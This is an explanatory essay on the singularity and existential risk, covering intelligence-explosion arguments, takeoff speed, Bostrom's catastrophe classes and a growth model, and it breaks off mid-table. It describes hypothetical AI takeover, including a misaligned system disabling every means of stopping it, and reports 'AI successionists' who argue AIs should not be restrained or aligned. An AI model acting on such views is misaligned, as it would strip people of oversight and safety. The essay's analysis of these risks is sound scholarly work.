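# Is the technological singularity an existential risk? The arguments from intelligence explosion and takeoff speed

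## What do "singularity", "intelligence explosion", "takeoff" and "existential risk" mean?

The technological singularity is a supposed break in human history that would follow the arrival of machines more intelligent than people. The argument is that such machines would take over invention, including the invention of better machines, and that earlier history would then no longer be a guide to what comes next. Among people who take the idea seriously, some hope for the end of disease and poverty, some fear the end of the human race, and many think either could happen. Mathematicians, a science-fiction writer and an inventor have each changed the idea, so the term "singularity" now covers several claims that can be true or false separately.

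### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The earliest known use of "singularity" in connection with technological progress is in Stanislaw Ulam's (1958) obituary of his friend, the mathematician John von Neumann, *John von Neumann 1903-1957*. Ulam recalled a conversation between them about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs could not continue as people knew them. Both men knew the term from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving normally, for instance by growing without limit. The remark is weak support for any claim about the origins of the modern idea, because it is only one sentence long, Ulam does not date the conversation or make clear which of them used the word, and nothing in it concerns intelligent machines.

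The idea of an intelligence explosion has been linked to human extinction since it was first proposed, in the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959). Good wrote that a machine skilled enough at design could start designing a better machine, and that an "explosion" would then occur. Machines would take over all the problems of science, and nobody would need to work. He thought that whether this led to a Utopia or to the extermination of humanity would depend on how the machines handled the problem. The important thing, in his view, was therefore to give them the aim of serving human beings.

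Six years later, in 1965, Good published the version that most writers quote. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". According to an article in Gizmodo, writers who quote the passage almost always omit this condition. The philosopher David Chalmers, for example, ends his quotation just before it in *The Singularity* (2010). Writers also tend to omit the paper's opening sentence, in which Good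 declares that human survival depends on building the machine early. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century.

Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who taught mathematics at San Diego State University, linked the word "singularity" to machine intelligence. In a 1983 magazine piece, he compared the coming change to the knotted space-time at the centre of a black hole. He gave a fuller account in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, where he described the singularity as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He forecast that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005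 or after 2030. He allowed for four routes to it: computers that "wake up", large networks that do the same, interfaces so close that their users become superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain.

Vinge argued for so deep a break by analogy with evolution. Animals adapt no faster than natural selection allows, whereas people can simulate possibilities in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would be as far from the human past as people are from other animals. Vinge thought that von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind, and that Good had grasped the essence of the runaway but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. The machine Good described would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. Vinge wrote that physical extinction was one possibility, and perhaps not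 the most frightening. He also described how his forecast might fail. Engineers might be unable to automate the design of ever more complex hardware, performance might level off early in the twenty-first century, and computers might never wake up, even though they were very powerful.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which predicted human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045. He kept both dates in a 2024 sequel. He relies more on trend curves than on Good's idea of a machine that designs machines. In *Singularity Hypotheses*, a 2012 essay collection, Eden, Moor and colleagues call this reasoning the argument from acceleration. Its advocates observe that technological progress has been speeding up for a long time, claim there are good reasons to expect this to continue for at least several more decades, and make predictions by extending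 the curves of computing and economic data.

### Three claims under one word

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, tried to clear up the confusion in a blog post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), which he had founded. He found three schools of thought, each with a modest core claim and a much bolder "strong" claim.

Accelerating change, the school he associates with Kurzweil, holds that technological progress speeds up further progress, so people who judge by the recent past will expect too little change. In the strong version, the curves are smooth enough to predict when inventions, including AI, will arrive. None of this requires a superhuman mind. If computers, batteries and gene sequencing all became cheaper at a steady exponential rate for another century while human engineers did all the designing, change would accelerate predictably without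 any machine outthinking people. Vinge considered a future of this kind, described it as a "glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed", and did not count it as the singularity.

Vinge's own school is that of the event horizon, named after the boundary of a black hole, from which no signal escapes. Its core claim is that minds better than ours will make the future different in kind. Its strong claim is that the future beyond that point is absolutely unpredictable, because anyone who could predict what a superior mind will do would have to be at least as clever. Yudkowsky's example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. You would have to play chess at its level to know where it would move. Deep Blue also shows that a horizon can exist without an intelligence explosion, since it played chess but did not design chess computers. The strong claim goes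 too far, however, because a spectator who could not predict Deep Blue's next move could still safely predict that it would win. If the future were completely unpredictable, nobody could assign a probability to human extinction or offer reassurance about it.

The intelligence explosion is Good's claim. Intelligence is the source of technology, so a technology that improves intelligence closes a loop. In the strong version the loop behaves like a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement setting off on average more than one further improvement of similar size, until progress runs at the speed of transistors instead of neurons. It could start from a standstill. Imagine that chips had not improved for twenty years, and that a laboratory then wrote a program able to find better learning algorithms for the chips already in its racks. There would be no accelerating curve to extrapolate beforehand,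 and there could still be an explosion. (An explosion of this kind, from better algorithms and training on a fixed stock of chips, now goes by the name of a software intelligence explosion.)

The core claims support one another, as Yudkowsky says, but the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, someone might predict what 2099 will be like by assuming that Moore's law, the observation that hardware capacity doubles about every two years, will still hold after smarter-than-human machines arrive. The strong horizon claim implies that no such forecast is possible, while the strong explosion claim implies that this one greatly underestimates progress, because the engineers improving the hardware would no longer be human.

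The distinction is still useful for reading the news. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that "we are now in the singularity", and added that the transition remained part of one exponential curve with no single decisive tipping point. He was describing accelerating change, and a reader could agree with him fully while remaining undecided about an intelligence explosion, let alone extinction.

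Chalmers divides the meanings of "singularity" slightly differently. He recognises a loose sense, in which ever faster technological change has unpredictable consequences, and a very strict one, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity. His core sense falls between these and refers to an intelligence explosion by Good's mechanism, whether or not anything becomes infinite. A mathematical singularity is a point in time at which a modelled quantity grows without limit, but Chalmers grants that physics would stop any real process short of infinity. He also separates an intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", in which machines design faster processors, run on them, and so design the next ones sooner. A machine might think a thousand times faster without thinking any better, or become cleverer without getting faster. The two explosions would work well together, which is probably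 why people often conflate them.

### A quantity, its growth and a break

Despite these differences, the claims have a common form. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) follows Eden and colleagues in finding three components in any singularity hypothesis: a quantity, a prediction that its growth will accelerate, and a claim that this growth will produce a discontinuity in human history.

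Writers choose different quantities, including computing power, the output of the world economy, and the intelligence of enhanced human beings. Eden and colleagues distinguish a family of scenarios in which biological or surgical enhancement produces a posthuman race, with no need for an artificial mind. Thorstad, like Good, chooses the general intelligence of artificial agents, which is the focus of most of the argument about existential risk. It is also the hardest of these quantities to measure. Thorstad and Chalmers both assume, for the sake of argument, that intelligence can be compared between a person and a machine, and both acknowledge that others doubt this.

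"Accelerating" is also ambiguous. A quantity that doubles every two years accelerates in absolute terms, because it gains more in each period than in the one before. But its percentage growth rate stays constant, and Thorstad calculates that it would take twenty years to increase a thousandfold. Most people who speak of an explosion mean something faster, in which the doubling time itself shrinks.

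Thorstad describes the discontinuity as a point beyond which humanity's fate depends largely on how people interact with artificial agents. Growth has to continue long enough to reach that point. Some advocates require a general intelligence two or three orders of magnitude above the human level, and Chalmers speaks of a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Rapid progress that ended slightly above the level of the best human scientists would be an enormous event, but it would not meet either description.

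### Mechanism, process and result

Writers use the remaining terms loosely and sometimes interchangeably. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), for example, use both "intelligence explosion" and "technological singularity" for the same chain of events, in which human-level AI leads fairly rapidly to systems far more capable than all of biological humanity. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, distinguish the terms more clearly. They treat recursive self-improvement as the mechanism, an intelligence explosion as the process it drives, and a singularity as the hypothetical end state.

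Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems help design better AI systems, which in turn contribute more to the design of their successors. A program that tunes itself to play better chess doesn't qualify, because it hasn't become better at improving programs. Zhang and colleagues distinguish three levels. The lowest is mere self-modification, as when a computer virus rewrites its own code to escape detection without becoming more capable. In weak self-improvement, a system gets better at its task within a fixed framework and eventually meets diminishing returns. In strong self-improvement, the system improves its capacity to improve. Zhang and colleagues have in mind systems that do this autonomously, but in the wider sense of recursive self-improvement, people may still do part of the work. A laboratory whose engineers use one model to help build the next has the beginnings of it.

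An intelligence explosion occurs when recursive self-improvement sharply accelerates AI progress, compressing years of advances into months or less. Recursive self-improvement does not guarantee an explosion. If each improvement led, on average, to half as much further improvement, the first would yield a half, then a quarter, then an eighth, and the total gain would approach just one extra improvement the size of the first. Much of the dispute between believers and sceptics is over whether self-improvement in real AI research would fade in this way or accelerate.

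Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. The term applies however the transition happens, so there could be a takeoff without an intelligence explosion if human researchers made the advances themselves over several decades. Takeoff speed refers to how long the transition takes, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's categories range from minutes to centuries.

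The result is superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly all cognitive work. A system that beats people at only one task, as Deep Blue did at chess, does not qualify. The definition does not require consciousness, although Vinge talks of computers waking up. Chalmers proposes to measure intelligence purely by behaviour, because systems with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious. Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a mind like ours running very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of a better kind. He doubted that a thousand years of a dog's thinking, run at any speed, would produce any human insight.

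### Existential and global catastrophe

None of the terms so far implies that anything bad happens. "Existential risk" does, and it comes from a different literature. Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) defines it as a risk that "Earth-originating intelligent life" will die out too early, or will suffer a drastic loss, which it can never make good, of its potential to develop in desirable ways. The risk is the chance of such an event, and the event itself is called an existential catastrophe. An engineered plague that left no survivors would be a clear example, but extinction is only one of Bostrom's four classes of existential catastrophe.

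A global catastrophe does harm on a world scale, but humanity could still recover from it. In *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Bostrom and the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković set only a rough threshold. Ten thousand deaths or ten billion dollars of damage would not count, ten million deaths or ten trillion dollars would, and they left the range in between vague. The influenza pandemic of 1918 qualifies because it killed tens of millions of people, yet the world's population was growing again within a few years. The distinction between global and existential catastrophe depends on recovery rather than the number of dead, so a disaster that killed nine in ten people would not be existential if the survivors could eventually rebuild what they had lost and go on from there.

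## Is a break in human history the same thing as an existential catastrophe?

A break in human history is a discontinuity, whether or not the change is welcome. An existential catastrophe is a permanent loss, though one might bring about the other. Bess (2020), in *Plan B for Strong AI*, describes a hard takeoff as "a major rupture in the fabric of history", and contrasts it with a slower route to superintelligence through relatively stable machines that never enter exponential cycles of self-improvement. The two routes differ in how suddenly superintelligence would arrive, and either could turn out well or badly.

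### Four combinations

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil predicts a rupture that goes well, in which people merge with their machines, disease and ageing end, and no clear line separates human from machine intelligence after 2045. Toby Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested calling this kind of event an "existential eucatastrophe", a term Greaves (2023) discusses in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. It means an event that raises the expected value of humanity's future by an amount comparable to everything that future was already worth. Past candidates include the origin of life and the industrial revolution, and "friendly" advanced AI is a possible future one. The industrial revolution is the closest comparison because it was plainly a break. Someone who knew only the farming economies of 1700 would have forecast 1900 very poorly.

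A break in history can also end in catastrophe, as Good acknowledged when he mentioned extermination. Suppose an AI system goes from human level to far beyond it in a few months, pursues an aim its developers did not intend, and, before killing anyone, disables every means of stopping it. The break and the loss would then happen together, but they would still be distinct, because the loss would have been just as great and the break much less sharp if the system had taken the same steps over eighty years.

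An existential catastrophe can happen without a rupture of this kind. Greaves lists a nuclear war or pandemic after which advanced civilisation never re-emerges, a totalitarian regime that takes permanent control of the world, and climate change so extreme that the Earth can support far fewer people for the rest of its history. None of these requires a machine more intelligent than people. AI might also cause a catastrophe without a rupture, for example if humans gradually lost influence.

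Finally, there might be neither a break in human history nor an existential catastrophe. Thorstad thinks the growth assumptions behind the singularity hypothesis lack support. If he is right, AI could go on improving for a century as aircraft did, with accidents and benefits on a familiar scale. Even without a break, though, Bostrom would count it as an existential catastrophe if progress levelled off for ever.

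### Bostrom's four classes

The classes in Bostrom's 2013 paper depend on the idea of technological maturity, by which he means a level of economic productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. The table lists the classes, with examples of how a singularity, or an attempt at one, might lead to each.

| Class | What happens | A possible route through a singularity |
|---|---|---|
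| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity | A misaligned superintelligence kills everyone |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity | A war over AI destroys industrial civilisation, which never recovers |
| Flawed realisation | Humanity reaches maturity in a way that is dismally and irremediably flawed | One group uses superintelligence to rule for ever |
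| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later ruins them for good | People and machines flourish together for centuries, then destroy each other |

Flawed realisation deserves more attention than it usually gets in discussions of the singularity. An intelligence explosion would push technology rapidly towards its limits, so if people survived one, stagnation would be unlikely and the danger would be reaching technological maturity in a bad form. One of Bostrom's examples is a rich and capable world in which machines without conscious experience have replaced people, so there is arguably nobody to enjoy the wealth.

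Permanent stagnation is the strangest of the four, since nobody has to die early or even be unhappy. Bostrom counts it because he measures the loss against what humanity could have become. If a billion people could live on Earth sustainably for another billion years, there would be about ten million billion lives of a hundred years each. Civilisations that spread through space, or minds that ran on computers, could make that number far larger. If humanity stayed at its present level until the planet became uninhabitable, it would lose almost all of this potential. A permanent ban on advanced AI could therefore be an existential catastrophe on his account, if humanity couldn't reach maturity without AI.

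Many readers find this an odd use of the word "existential". Torres notes in IEET's *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* that writers more often use the term for human extinction, and that Bostrom can include the other cases only by stipulating that people may survive a "terminal" event. The complaint is fair as a point about language, but it does not show that the wider category is useless, since a permanent world dictatorship might be about as bad as extinction and people have reason to prevent both.

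Greaves offers a way to make "drastic loss" more exact. Let E₀ be the expected value of humanity's future before some event, E₁ its expected value given the event, and Eₓ its expected value if humanity went extinct at once and painlessly. The event is an existential catastrophe if

E₀ − E₁ > α(E₀ − Eₓ),

where α is a large fraction. She thinks 90% a natural choice and 50% also reasonable.

On this definition, whether missing a good singularity would be a catastrophe depends on how likely a good singularity was in the first place. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a future that reaches technological maturity and uses it well is worth 100, a future of permanent stagnation 10, and extinction 0. If the first two each have a 50% chance, the expected value is 55, and an event that made stagnation certain would destroy 45 of it, or 82%. That is a catastrophe if α is 50% but not if it is 90%.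 If maturity had only a 5% chance and stagnation 95%, the expected value would be 14.5, and the same event would destroy only 31% of it. Greaves adds that never achieving something may not be an "event" in the ordinary sense.

Her paper also helps with the question of whether a rupture could itself be the catastrophe. In her example of a secret lock-in, a dictatorship takes over the world with the help of powerful AI, and only its inner circle knows that nobody will ever be able to overthrow it. If the population found out, its expectations would collapse, but the catastrophe would already have happened at the takeover. Greaves therefore leans towards judging an event by what it would bring about, not by what it would be evidence for. We can judge a rupture the same way. Suppose that fast takeoffs happen mostly in worlds where developers were careless about the aims of their machines. Learning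 that a takeoff was fast would then be very bad news, even if the carelessness, rather than the speed, caused all the damage.

### State risks and step risks

Bostrom also distinguishes the danger of being in a condition from the danger of changing it, which matters for the singularity. As the EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* explains, a state risk accumulates for as long as people remain in a given state. For example, a large asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk arises only when a transition begins, and its total does not generally depend on how long the transition takes. AI is perhaps the clearest example of a step risk. If the danger lies in building the first superintelligence, building it in 2080 instead of 2040 does not in itself increase that danger.

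There is a general reason to bring state risks to an end soon, but no general reason either to hurry a step or to postpone it. That depends on what people would do with the extra time. Suppose that superintelligence built now had a 10% chance of ending in existential catastrophe, and that a century of safety research would cut this to 5%. If other dangers meanwhile ran at one in a thousand per year, waiting would raise the total risk to about 14%. If they ran at one in ten thousand, waiting would lower it to about 6%. (These figures are illustrations and nobody has measured the real ones.)

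*Superintelligence 27*, part of an online reading guide to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, reports that he judged the state risks of the world before AI to be low compared with the step risk of AI. This was a large part of why he thought fast progress in computer hardware was undesirable. The guide also reports that Kenzi Amodei disagrees, citing the "Great Filter", which is whatever prevents most lifeless planets from producing civilisations visible across space. If part of that filter lies ahead of humanity and is something other than AI, waiting is more dangerous than Bostrom supposed.

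The calculation also depends on whose interests are counted. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only people who already exist, all of whom will otherwise die, and compares developing superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal". He finds that, for them, even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. For example, if people have forty years left on average, and a superintelligence that served them would give them a thousand, then even a 95% chance of immediate death would leave them with an average of fifty.

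The result depends on leaving out everyone who might live later, and those people supply nearly all the value in Bostrom's earlier case for preventing existential catastrophe. Some of the people it does count also reject it. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström, who is 58 and mentions his own chances of reaching 65, finds the paper's accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances.

### If machines inherit the world

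Bostrom's definition refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life", which could include non-human successors. If humanity ended but machines went on to build a civilisation full of art, friendship and discovery, would that be an existential catastrophe?

Greaves thinks the end of the human species need not be an existential catastrophe. From an impartial point of view, the disappearance of a biological species does not matter in itself, since our descendants might evolve into a new species without anyone having cause to mourn. On her account, humans are special because of their intelligence and their high capacity for well-being, and a successor that shared these properties could carry on what mattered. Even a takeover by machines without feelings might not be a catastrophe if the machines created great numbers of other beings with good lives.

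Some AI researchers have gone further and welcomed the prospect. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec describes intelligent machines as humanity's offspring, who will work for us for a time and then seek their own fortunes, "while we, their aged parents, silently fade away". Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (the training of machines by reward), argued in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Richard Sutton*) that succession to digital intelligence, or to humans augmented by it, is inevitable. His reasons are that humanity has no unified view of how to run the world, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He thinks people can choose whether to take pride in the succession.

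This is an incomplete argument that succession would be good. All four steps could be true and the outcome could still be terrible. People who fear extinction by AI also rely on the last step. Moravec's comparison with children has a similar gap, because children do not usually kill their parents, and parents have much better reason to believe that their children are conscious.

The view still has followers. The journalist Sigal Samuel, who attended a symposium of "AI successionists" for *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, reports that they think AIs could become our moral superiors. They conclude that it is wrong to restrain AIs or even to align them with human values, and that people should hand over the world to them even if humanity then goes extinct. Employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI were in the audience, although their attendance does not show that they agreed.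 *The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that the view appeals to people because thinking about the risks of AI is painful, and a story in which replacement is desirable, heroic or inevitable relieves the pain. That may well be why some people believe it, but a belief that people hold because it comforts them can still be true, so the explanation does not affect Greaves's argument.

People who regard the loss of humanity as itself the catastrophe have several arguments. Kasirzadeh, in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), deliberately departs from Bostrom's wider wording and defines existential risk by the extinction of humanity or an unrecoverable decline in its potential to thrive. Under that definition, losing humanity would be an existential catastrophe however well the machines did. A definition proves nothing by itself, but this one reflects a serious idea, that people value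 particular things as well as total welfare. Parents who lost a child would not feel compensated if a happier child were born next door. Greaves cites the philosopher Samuel Scheffler for a case against extinction that does not rest on adding up welfare. Scheffler argues that much of what people care about depends on there being later generations to carry it on.

*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the literary theory book *Calamity Theory*, raises a related objection, that Bostrom fails to recognise genocide as an existential threat. The chapter argues that genocide fits his own definition because those who commit it seek to remove some ways of being human from the earth permanently. Bostrom could answer that humanity's total potential may recover even after such a crime. But if no other people's flourishing can make up for the permanent loss of one people, it is hard to see why the flourishing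 of machines should make up for the loss of all peoples.

How machines came to replace humanity also matters. Humanity might dwindle over many centuries because people freely chose to have few children or to change themselves, or a superintelligence might kill eight billion people in a week. Most moral views would condemn the killing whatever came after it, although an impartial observer who looked only at the distant future might rank the two cases equally.

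The dispute concerns only successors that flourish. If a misaligned machine killed everyone and then filled the planet with equipment for some trivial purpose, Greaves's condition would not be met, and she and Kasirzadeh would both call the result a catastrophe. Even someone who accepts the condition would need to know beforehand that the successors were conscious and that their lives would be good. There is still no agreed test for machine consciousness, so handing over the world could produce Bostrom's rich and empty civilisation by mistake.

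### Can anyone assign a risk beyond the horizon?

If the strong form of Vinge's claim were true, nobody could estimate the danger at all. Assigning equal odds to each outcome would not help, because the risk would be 50% if the outcomes were divided into good and bad, but 67% if they were divided into extinction, dictatorship and success. Greaves discusses an everyday version of the problem. Helping somebody across the road might change who meets whom and which children are born, and so lead to a tyranny a century later, but so might not helping. Since nobody can trace these effects, the possibility of tyranny gives no reason to act one way or the other. If the consequences of superintelligence were equally obscure, they would give no reason for caution.

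The reply is that they are not equally obscure. Events are often unpredictable in detail (nobody can forecast the stock market day by day), but we can still know a good deal about the general shape of what may happen. Three considerations are available to us now, before any singularity.

One feature of an existential catastrophe is irreversibility. People who have died stay dead, and a group that has lost all its power to a far more capable opponent is unlikely to get it back. The loss does not have to be certain to last. Greaves describes a dictatorship with a "narrow escape hatch", which will very probably last until humanity dies out but has around a 1% chance of being overthrown. She still counts the takeover as an existential catastrophe, because it has moved nearly all the probability from much better futures to much worse ones. If humanity's potential were measured only by the best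 future still possible, the takeover would not count as a loss.

A superintelligence's motives can also support a forecast, even if no one can predict its next action. Deep Blue's spectators knew that it was playing to win, even when they could not predict its moves. If a machine's aims leave no place for human welfare, its greater ability is a reason to expect worse results for people. This forecast is only as reliable as our knowledge of the machine's aims, and whether anyone can discover them is a large, separate question.

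Investigators can also study the transition before any horizon is reached. Human laboratories would produce the first machines capable of starting an explosion, and those machines would run on chips that people made, under rules that people wrote or neglected to write. Since the danger of superintelligence is mainly a step risk, the most important part of it is also the part for which evidence is easiest to get. None of these considerations yields a precise probability, but they give reasons to think that some ways of building superintelligence are more dangerous than others, which is more than the strong horizon claim would allow.

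A break in human history may look different to those inside the society that causes it and those outside. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the AI researcher Marcus Hutter imagines a society of minds that run on ever faster computers. If the minds and their virtual surroundings speed up together, they notice no acceleration in their own lives, but see the outside world slow down. At a thousand times human speed, they would live through a thousand years of history in one of our years, and that history might seem quite gradual to them. Outside observers would see computers taking up more and more resources, and activity too fast to follow. They might not recognise the activity as intelligent, since perfectly compressed information looks like random noise to anyone without the key. Hutter therefore doubts that either group would necessarily witness an intelligence explosion.

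So whether there has been a break in history depends partly on the observer's speed and understanding. An existential catastrophe is not relative in this way. Greaves allows that the judgement that something is an existential catastrophe may depend on the evidence a person has, but whether humanity survives does not depend on the observer's speed.

### Is the singularity a religious idea?

Some scholars think that the story of a coming rupture is religious prophecy in technical language. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, argues in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) that Moravec, Kurzweil and others repeat the pattern of Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing. In his account, they are dissatisfied with the present world and the mortal body, expect a new world, and promise new bodies, or none, to those who enter it. An outline of apocalyptic prophecy from the Social Science Research Council begins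 with a corrupt present, followed by a warning, a period of trials that leaves only the worthy, and a climax at which humanity's survival is at stake. The singularity fits these stages easily. On a podcast hosted by Illing, Samuel also finds borrowed ideas of salvation and transcendence in AI successionism.

The resemblance is strong in Kurzweil's case but weaker in Good's, whose argument includes a premise about machine design and does not promise eternal life. A pattern made of a warning, a time of trouble and a threat to survival also fits many real dangers. Physicists who warned of nuclear war in the 1950s told a story of this form, and the missiles they warned about were real.

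The usual reply, which is correct, is that an idea's origins do not determine whether it is true. Astronomy developed alongside astrology, and nobody rejects the orbit of Mars for that reason. But the reply does not fully answer the criticism, because people who want salvation, or find the end of the world exciting, may accept weaker evidence for it than for a duller forecast. The sensible response is to check the evidence more carefully and to notice when predicted dates pass.

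In *Software Immortals*, her 2012 contribution to the essay collection edited by Eden and colleagues, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot objects to what the story claims, whatever its origins. She compares the promise that people will live for ever as software with religious promises of resurrection, and argues that it inherits the old problem of showing that the being who wakes up afterwards is the same person who died. This problem applies to the happy case described above. If a copy of someone's mind in a computer is not that person, then a world where everyone "uploads" and discards the body is a world where humanity has died and left successors behind.

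The objection applies to the promise of paradise, not to the danger. Someone could reject immortality, digital heaven and all of Kurzweil's dates, and still think that a machine smarter than people might kill them. Bostrom wanted to separate the two when he gave up the word "singularity" in *Superintelligence*. He wrote that people had used it in too many senses and that it had acquired an "unholy (yet almost millenarian) aura of techno-utopian connotations", most of them irrelevant to his argument. He kept the term "intelligence explosion" and devoted a chapter to how fast one might happen.

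## Why would self-improving machines produce an intelligence explosion, and what are the objections?

Good thought that a machine better than people at designing machines would unquestionably set off an intelligence explosion, but he did not estimate how much better each machine would be than the one before. Later philosophers have tried to estimate this, and their critics mostly dispute that part of their arguments.

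### From human-level AI to superintelligence

Chalmers turned Good's paragraph into a formal argument, so that an opponent has to choose a premise to deny. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for superintelligence. The premises are:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
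3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

It follows that there will be AI++ before too long. Each premise is qualified with "absent defeaters", which allows for events such as wars or bans. By "before long" Chalmers means within centuries, and by "soon after" within decades, so someone could accept the argument and still expect a takeoff lasting decades.

Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. First, the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its approximate behaviour. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. Some philosophers hold that the mind does things no computer program could do. Chalmers answers that the argument does not require a conventional computer, because if the brain relies on unusual quantum processes,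 engineers could build machines that use them too. Someone who thinks a non-physical mind steers the brain can still reject the premise, and Chalmers does not regard that question as entirely settled.

The second premise requires people to first build AI by what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Sexual reproduction, the usual way of producing human-level intelligence, is not extendible, because parents cannot have more intelligent children by getting better at conceiving them. Brain emulation is not extendible either, because a more exact copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Programming, machine learning and artificial evolution all seem to be extendible. One possible objection is that humans are already at the upper limit of intelligence, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if evolution had recently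 reached that limit.

That leaves the third premise, which contains the explosion.

### The proportionality thesis

Suppose people build a machine somewhat more intelligent than themselves, this machine builds another that exceeds it by at least the same ratio, and so on. For each step, Chalmers relies on a "proportionality thesis" that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the 49th will be more than a hundred times as intelligent as the people who built the first.

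He also describes how the thesis could fail. The first 10% gain might lead to a gain of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, so that even an endless series of machines would never get more than about 21% above the starting point. The first step is the same in both cases, so an observer who had seen only one generation of improvement could not tell which series it belonged to.

The argument needs the thesis to hold only for one kind of system, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence, so "always" is stronger than necessary. Chalmers also shows how to state the argument without assuming that intelligence is a single thing. It needs only a capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming ability, and another capacity that people care about and that rises with it. This version faces a new difficulty, which he calls a correlation obstacle. Programming ability might explode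 while the ability to settle wars or run a laboratory stayed the same.

More recent writers often talk about research instead of intelligence. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI able to substitute for human research labour would probably compress decades of scientific and technological progress into years or months. In a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, Eric Drexler treats automating research and development as the most direct path to an explosion, and finds no natural role in it for an AI agent that transforms itself. The feedback loop of self-improvement could run through an industry of specialised tools.

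Chalmers supports proportionality with one historical example. He says that Alan Turing's design ability was only a relatively small amount greater than an average person's, yet Turing could design a computer and the average person could design nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one point on a long curve, and a favourable one, because it comes from the first years of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. He adds that the example switches from intelligence to design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer. It also isn't clear that Turing's advantage in design was small, or that the machines he designed could design anything.

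These criticisms succeed. Chalmers claimed only "some plausibility" for the thesis, but we cannot infer from one case from the 1930s and 1940s what the fortieth generation of self-improving machines would do. Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, support the point about design. They distinguish intelligence from "techne", the ability to solve problems with the help of tools and other artefacts, and observe that human techne has improved greatly over history while human intelligence has hardly changed. Turing had centuries of mathematics to draw on, so the computer is poor evidence of what his brain could do alone.

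Chalmers expects that if there is no explosion, the reason will probably be a defeater, which is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create more intelligent ones. Some defeaters are situational, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy. Others are motivational, such as people deciding against building AI+, or an AI+ deciding that a successor was not in its interests. He thinks motivational defeaters are more likely. But when he discussed with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the United States government might try to prevent AI+, the consensus was that it would not, because a foreign power might then build it first.

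### Optimisation power and recalcitrance

Bostrom, in *Superintelligence*, asks how fast the improvement would go. He writes the rate at which a system's intelligence I increases as

dI/dt = O / R,

where O is "optimisation power", the amount of design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by its quality. R is "recalcitrance", the amount of that effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. Recalcitrance can rise and fall. In a jigsaw puzzle the corners and edges are easy, the middle is slow, and the last pieces are easy again because so few places remain.

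At first, people supply nearly all the optimisation power. Later the system may reach a "crossover", after which it supplies most of that power itself. From then on, each gain in its ability also adds to the effort behind the next gain. If recalcitrance stays constant and the system does all the work, its intelligence grows exponentially.

Bostrom's best-known example goes further. Imagine that a constant outside effort c doubles the system's capacity every 18 months, roughly the pace of Moore's law combined with better software. Constant effort can produce steady doubling only if recalcitrance falls as capacity rises, in proportion to 1/I. Now let the system contribute effort equal to its own capacity, and start the clock when its contribution equals the outside effort, so that I = c. The equation becomes

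dI/dt = (c + I) × I,

and its solution, with t in months, is

I = c × 2^(t/18) / (2 − 2^(t/18)).

At 18 months the bottom of the fraction reaches zero and I goes to infinity. The table shows the doublings on the way.

| Capacity compared with the start | Months since the start | Months taken by this doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 4 times | 12.2 | 4.7 |
| 8 times | 14.9 | 2.7 |
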